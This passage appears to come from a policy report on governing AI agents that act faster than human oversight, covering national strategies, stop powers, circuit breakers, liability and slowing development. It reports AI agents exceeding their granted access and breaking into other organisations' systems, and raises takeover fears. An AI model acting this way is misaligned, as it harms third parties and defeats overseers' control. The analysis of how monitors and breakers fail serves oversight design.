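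The promise is not yet a full set of controls for agents. The announced duties fall on the companies that develop the most advanced models, and may not reach an Australian insurer that builds an agent on someone else's model and lets it cancel policies. The government also has not announced a power to stop an agent in an emergency. The threat of large penalties can give companies a strong reason to stop their own agents, but a penalty usually comes long after the harm.

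Australia's change of course shows how quickly a strategy can become outdated. It also suggests that ministers may not accept binding rules until a serious incident occurs. A government could avoid the same problem by deciding in advance what kind of incident would make it move from voluntary measures to law.

### China and the United Arab Emirates

China combines rapid adoption with stronger legal powers over AI services than the other countries in the table. In August 2025 its State Council set targets for the use of agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets apply to the whole economy and do not specify how much freedom any agent should have.

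The legal powers come from rules written mainly for other purposes. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to deal with illegal content, and let the authorities order a service suspended if its provider refuses to correct a violation. A regulator might use this power against a dangerous agent, but the measures focus on text, images and other content, and an agent can do serious damage inside a company's network without producing anything illegal to publish.

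Since November 2025, Chinese cyber law has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour, compared with 24 hours in the British bill. An operator may know very little after an hour, so the early report is useful mainly as a warning to other operators. As in Britain, the organisation under attack must make the report, so it has to notice the attack first.

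China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, deals more directly with loss of human control. It can guide developers and people who write technical standards, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

The United Arab Emirates has set itself a harder practical test. If its government handled one million transactions a day and agents took over half, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 500 mistakes a day. Correcting them at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. That would be manageable if people could find the mistakes, but some would affect residents who do not know that they can complain or that an agent made the decision.

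A target expressed as a share of operations also gives officials a reason to count the easy cases. One government could reach 50% with appointment reminders and address changes, which an agent can handle safely and staff can reverse. Another could report the same figure while taking a far greater risk, because its agents also cancel visas and refuse business licences. Residents would learn much more than they do from the percentage if governments published the permitted actions, the error rate and the time it takes to reverse a mistake.

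## What a renewed strategy would need to decide

A government cannot publish its agents' error rates, or let anyone stop a faulty agent, until it has settled who must do what. For systems that act at machine speed, a renewed strategy needs to answer six questions, roughly in this order:

- Which systems do the rules cover?
- Who sets the limits on what those systems may do?
- What monitoring do the rules require?
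- Who can order a stop, on what evidence and with what appeal?
- Who pays?
- What makes the government revise the rules?

### Which systems to cover

A government can select systems by the capability of the underlying model, by the sector that uses them, or by what they can reach.

The leading developers favour basing regulation on capability. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic expects the computing needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it proposes reviewing these thresholds at least once a year and eventually measuring capability directly.

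OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower values are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values, because they come from the company's internal code.

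The EU's AI Act selects many systems by use, such as hiring, and the American framework of March 2026 relies on existing regulators for each sector. Gleb Tsipursky's authority ladder instead classifies agents by what they can reach or change. This is the most useful test for systems that act faster than people can oversee them, because a modest model with permission to pay benefits can empty a budget overnight, which a far more advanced model that only drafts letters cannot do. A government could apply its rules to every agent that moves money, deletes records, controls equipment or sends out personal data, and exempt those that do so only on a small scale.

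But an agent may reach more than its owner intended. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face although OpenAI had not given them access to it. A government can therefore use the access test for organisations that deploy agents, but it also needs the capability test to cover developers' experiments with advanced models.

### Who sets the limits

Singapore largely leaves an agent's limits to the organisation that uses it, which usually knows best how much harm a mistake would do. A regulator can't work out, for example, how many laptops a particular hospital can spare. But an organisation under pressure to save money may choose loose limits, and the people its agent harms may have had no say in that choice.

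Parliament could list the decisions that always need a person, the regulator could require every covered agent to have a cap and a tested way to stop it, and the organisation could choose the numerical limits. A named manager would sign the limits and answer for the results.

In a federal country, the strategy would also need to decide whether national or state law prevails. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that US federal law set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas the March framework would override many state laws. Uniform rules cost less to comply with, but if they are weak, states cannot strengthen them.

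### How much monitoring to require

The main decision for an organisation that uses agents is which actions a monitor must check before they take effect and which only need to be logged. Payments and disclosures of personal data should be checked beforehand.

Developers' duties need to begin before a model is released. Amodei's principles include a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or starts using one internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That requirement would have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

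Amodei also wants a law to require embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that developers have not fully delivered the "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A law would have to list the records and systems that evaluators can see, since a company can interpret "employee-like access" narrowly.

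### Who can order a stop

The US government has already used laws written for another purpose to halt AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Export controls can keep a model away from foreigners, but they don't help much in deciding when a faulty agent is safe to restart.

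Amodei would let authorities block a model's release, training or internal use under clear procedures if it posed an unacceptable risk. The procedures would have to specify how much evidence an official needs. Suppose that a stop costs C, that a faulty agent would do harm H if it kept running, and that stopping it would prevent all of that harm. A stop is then worth ordering if

probability that the agent is faulty > C / H

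If stopping a purchasing agent for an hour costs $2,000 and a faulty one would waste $1 million in that time, stopping it is justified once the chance of a fault exceeds 0.2%. An official who waited until a fault was more likely than not would act far too late. But if closing a developer's main model for a month costs $500 million and would prevent $5 billion in harm, the chance of that harm has to exceed 10% to justify the closure.

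The rules could therefore allow a short stop on suspicion and require more evidence for a longer one. For example, a duty officer could stop an agent for 24 hours, the head of the regulator could extend the stop to two weeks with written reasons, and only a court could extend it beyond that. The owner could appeal at once, but the agent would stay off until someone heard the appeal.

Amodei models such an authority on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States. The response to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows that regulators who know much the same facts can reach different decisions because they require different amounts of proof. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The FAA waited until 13 March, when it had evidence linking the two crashes.

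Some critics worry more about the officials who could stop AI agents than about the agents themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the people who would hold the kill switch. Automatic expiry of stop orders, published reasons and compensation for baseless stops would address much of this concern. But an official could still privately threaten a company with a stop to get a favour, and the company would have no order to appeal against.

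### Who pays

A renewed strategy would need to decide who pays for independent testing of AI systems. If taxpayers fund it, ministers can cut the budget when money is short. Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would hire at least one independent evaluator themselves, which creates a conflict of interest because the evaluator is paid by the company it assesses. A levy on developers avoids both problems if the regulator chooses the testers. American national banks already pay fees that fund their federal supervisor.

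A levy of 0.1% on AI revenue would bring in $500,000 a year from a developer at Anthropic's $500 million threshold and $50 million from one with $50 billion in revenue. The levy on two companies of the larger size could fund an institute about as big as Britain's.

Organisations that use agents would pay for their own logs and monitors. When a ministry decides whether to buy an agent, it should include these costs and the salaries of the people who investigate alerts. Otherwise it will overestimate how much the agent saves.

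### When to revise the rules

A fixed date is the simplest trigger, and officials can't easily argue that it hasn't arrived. But AI may change much more in the same interval than it used to. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

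A capability threshold would respond to that acceleration, but only as well as someone can measure capability. Incidents are easier to recognise, but they may happen too often for officials to finish one new strategy before the next is required. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists four disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' systems. A fifth disclosure concerned attempts on a Canadian government website, though the research lab Transluce did not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI. All five came between 21 July and 28 September 2026, about one every two weeks.

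Developers may also disclose incidents late. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

A government could use each of the three triggers for a different purpose. It would renew the whole strategy on a fixed date and order new tests when a model passed a capability threshold. After a serious incident, the minister would have 30 days to report publicly whether the current rules would have prevented it and, if not, which rule to change.

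### A benefits agent that pays the wrong people

A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI agent that normally pays two $500 claims a second. After a faulty update, the agent pays ten a second, all of them in error, and the agency loses $5,000 every second.

If staff find the fault and stop the agent after 45 minutes, it will have paid 27,000 claims totaling $13.5 million. A circuit breaker that stops it after 60 seconds would limit this to 600 claims and $300,000. This breaker counts the payments at the end of each minute and halts the agent if there were more than 300. The usual number is 120 per minute. A running count would reach 300 in half a minute and cut the loss to about $150,000.

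The table shows how much the agency would lose if it had only one control besides its staff:

| Control | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Staff stop the agent after 45 minutes | $13.5 million |
| Cap of $5 million an hour | The agent reaches the cap in just under 17 minutes | $5 million |
| Monitor that blocks 90% of wrong payments | The other 10% go out until staff stop the agent | $1.35 million |
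| Circuit breaker | The agent stops after one minute | $300,000 |
| Two-hour hold on every payment | Staff have 75 minutes to cancel the payments before the first one leaves | Nothing, if they manage it |

The controls can also interfere with one another. If the monitor blocks 90% of the payments, only 60 a minute go out, which is half the usual number. The breaker doesn't trip, and the agency loses $1.35 million instead of the $300,000 it would have lost with the breaker alone. An agency that tested each control separately might never discover this problem. The agency can fix it by having the breaker count the payments the agent attempts, not just those that go out. The breaker then trips after a minute, and only 60 wrong payments, worth $30,000, get through.

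The monitor's 90% is also misleading here. A single fault caused all the wrong payments, so the monitor may well catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

The hold works best in this case, and it needs no AI. It extends the time available to respond, so a fairly slow human response is good enough. But it also makes every claimant wait two hours longer, so the agency might exempt emergency payments from the hold and give them a much lower cap.

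Testing could have prevented the incident. If staff had run the updated agent on 1,000 old claims with known answers, they would almost certainly have noticed a fault this large. A prompt report could warn other agencies that had bought the same software, though it would not get the affected agency's money back.

Getting the money back is harder than it appears from the amounts alone. Some people will have spent it on rent, honestly believing it was theirs, and a demand for $500 could hurt them more than the mistake hurt the agency.

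### Wrong decisions that look normal

Now suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake. It decides 10,000 claims a day and normally refuses 2,000 of them. After an update, it misreads irregular wages and wrongly refuses another 100 families a day. The refusal rate rises from 20% to 21%, which could easily be ordinary variation.

None of the controls in the table would catch this. Spending falls slightly, so the agent stays below its cap and the breaker doesn't trip. A monitor that relies on the same wage records won't flag the refusals. Nobody files an incident report, because nobody knows there has been an incident. Some families will appeal, but others will assume the agency is right.

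Staff can find such errors by checking refusals at random. If they reopen 100 of the 2,100 refusals each day, they can expect about five to be wrong, and the chance that none are is below 1%. At half an hour per case, this takes 50 hours of work a day, or about seven people. But they will recognise the mistake only if they look beyond the file, for instance by phoning the family to ask how its wages vary.

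People can also build the error into the rules. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, the government divided people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and demanded money back if their benefits then looked too high. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Because officials had approved the method, an action envelope would have enforced it, and a monitor that checked whether the software followed its instructions would have detected no error.

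### Cost and lost innovation

PPC Land reports that Trump's June order became weaker after industry pushback. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an early draft gave the government 90 days with a new model before release, about three times as long as the signed version allows.

Delay can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose almost 16% that day, but this is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned, since it reflects only one day's trading and the same announcement contained other news about Anthropic's business.

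Controls on agents in use can be much less disruptive than delaying a model. If the breaker mistakenly stopped a working benefits agent for ten minutes, about 1,200 people would get their money slightly late. The agency could tolerate many such stops to avoid a single $13 million loss.

Le Pogam makes a different objection, that rules that take many lawyers to follow let established companies "close the club" behind them. Thresholds like Anthropic's partly address this by exempting nearly all start-ups. But the largest developers could still influence the standards, and a start-up that grows past $500 million in revenue would have to follow rules its rivals had helped write. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing drafts and giving smaller companies and customers seats on its committees.

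### Compliance on paper

A company may produce excellent documents and change very little. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy. He thinks a determined developer could probably game any required risk report without much difficulty.

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a preprint that reviews 130 studies, makes a similar complaint about "performative governance", in which organisations have mature procedures but little scientific evidence that they work. It proposes pass-or-fail gates, under which a model that fails one critical test is not released, however well it does on the others. This is sensible, but the review needs careful reading because it describes the Hugging Face incident mainly as a leak of access keys, while the investigators described an attack by AI agents.

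Unannounced drills are the best way to counter compliance that exists only on paper. An inspector can send the benefits agency 600 false claims in a minute and time how long the agent takes to stop. If the pattern varies from one drill to the next, the agency can prepare only by having a stop mechanism that works.

### State monitoring powers turned on citizens

Requiring organisations to log every action an agent takes may also create a record of people's lives. The log of a personal assistant would show what its user bought, whom she wrote to and which clinic she contacted. A government that collected such logs to supervise agents could use them to look for tax evaders or protesters.

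In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to search for benefit fraud, because the law authorizing it did not protect privacy well enough.

A government can require organisations to keep logs for a fixed time without collecting the logs itself. Officials would need a court's permission to read personal data in them, except in an emergency. Regulators could do most of their testing with data about invented people. A strategy should also separate AI supervision from policing and intelligence. The United States has made that harder by putting the director of national intelligence in charge of coordinating AI policy.

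Independence also matters because many of the fastest systems will belong to the state. A regulator that can stop a bank's agent but not a ministry's would be no help to the families in the benefits example.

### Rules that date within a year

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will have advanced further before a legislature finishes its work. Amin and colleagues describe the opposite danger, acting too early, which is part of the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a government can easily change a technology but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change.

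Some rules last because they contain few technical details. The SEC's 2010 market access rule still applies, although trading software has changed enormously, because it limits orders regardless of which program produced them. A law on agents could similarly require a cap, a log and a tested stop. Specific numbers, such as a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, belong in standards that the regulator updates every year.

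### Countries that import their AI

A country without a leading developer cannot inspect a training run in California or order the developer to stop it. It can also lose access to a model overnight because of someone else's decision. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement when Anthropic suspended the model.

Such a country still has some influence as a customer. Its ministries can refuse to buy any agent that doesn't come with a local stop control, incident reports and a fallback that works if the supplier withdraws the model. Suppliers may find it easy to ignore one small ministry, so governments could agree on the same contract terms and buy together.

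Restricting market access puts more pressure on developers, because it affects their private customers too. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes. But a country that blocks a model also deprives its own firms of it, and a developer may leave a small market rather than change its product.

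Alliances can provide tests and warnings that a country could not get alone. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols between countries. An importing country should ask for the right to receive reports directly, since an ally may hesitate to pass on bad news about one of its own companies.

### Liability and insurance

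Some people would rather make companies pay for harm than tell them in advance how to prevent it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes him as saying "If your product does that, you are responsible" about AI that hacks websites.

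Liability gives a company a reason to prevent damage, even of kinds that no official foresaw, and lets it choose the cheapest way to do so. Insurers could add expertise by charging less to cover agents whose shutdown mechanisms have been tested.

These incentives weaken if victims can't prove who harmed them. Suppose a fault does $10 million of damage, but victims can trace and prove only one such fault in five. The company then expects to pay $2 million per fault, so it has too little reason to prevent them. If an agent wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person may never find out that the refusal was wrong. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company and its insurer can pay, and insurers have little past data for setting prices. If thousands of customers use the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

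Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would not let a company escape liability just by following the rules. This arrangement is better for fast systems because the agency needs its circuit breaker to work within a minute, while a court may take years to decide who owes the $300,000.

Clayton does not rely on liability alone either. He says the Force is considering mandatory incident reports, and cites a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

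### Industry self-regulation

Self-regulation can be stricter than the White House accord, which leaves companies to supervise themselves. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let leading AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation.

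FINRA is a private body, but most brokers that deal with the public must join it, and the SEC oversees its work. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the industry. An AI equivalent could hire specialists at industry salaries and update standards faster than a legislature could. It would need compulsory membership and a government overseer, because otherwise a company could resign to avoid an order.

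Even Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But he wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislation is under way, because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

### Refusing to deploy

If nobody can oversee a system effectively, a government can decide not to use it. Ben Green proposes that agencies be required to prove their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, so they could not adopt one if the proof failed. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring.

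Under the time condition, an agent should not have permission to act if neither people nor a tested automatic control can respond within the time budget. The benefits agency might let its agent approve claims, because a hold makes wrong payments recoverable, but not refuse them, because the agency has no dependable way to find wrongful refusals. People would then decide the 2,000 or so doubtful cases a day.

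Refusing to use an agent can also harm people. If staff take 60 days to decide those cases, some families will lose their homes while they wait. Before it rejects the agent, the agency should compare the harm from the agent's errors with the harm from its own staff's errors and delays. Refusal also cannot protect a country from agents that others deploy, because a government has much less control over criminals or foreign armies than over its own purchases.

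### Slowing development itself

Another way to help oversight keep up is to slow the arrival of more capable models. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

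Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why they turned to the government. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing, whether or not its rivals stop. Anthropic's delay shows that one company can slow down a little alone. But Google's release of four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November shows why a company might hesitate to do so for long.

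Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the letter in September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also worried, without offering a measured forecast, that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among democratic countries and their companies, and then talks with authoritarian governments. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on safety.

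His November essay adds a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. If a new generation normally took six months, a 90-day wait could extend that to at most nine months, or less if other work continued during the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

Others think this is too little. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter supporting a moratorium on superintelligence. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He also believes companies can build it safely, though thezvi says he asserts this without arguing much for it.

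*AI as Normal Technology* makes the opposite criticism. It treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies, and predicts that its largest economic effects will take decades. If that is right, drastic restrictions could do more harm than good, and governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. A hold on payments and a tested fallback are useful whichever view is right.

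International agreement looks distant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that bind his competitors, though that does not make his argument wrong.

Pacing would give a state institute more time to test each new model and a regulator more time to update its standards. But it would not affect agents already at work, so the benefits agent would still lose $5,000 a second until something stopped it.
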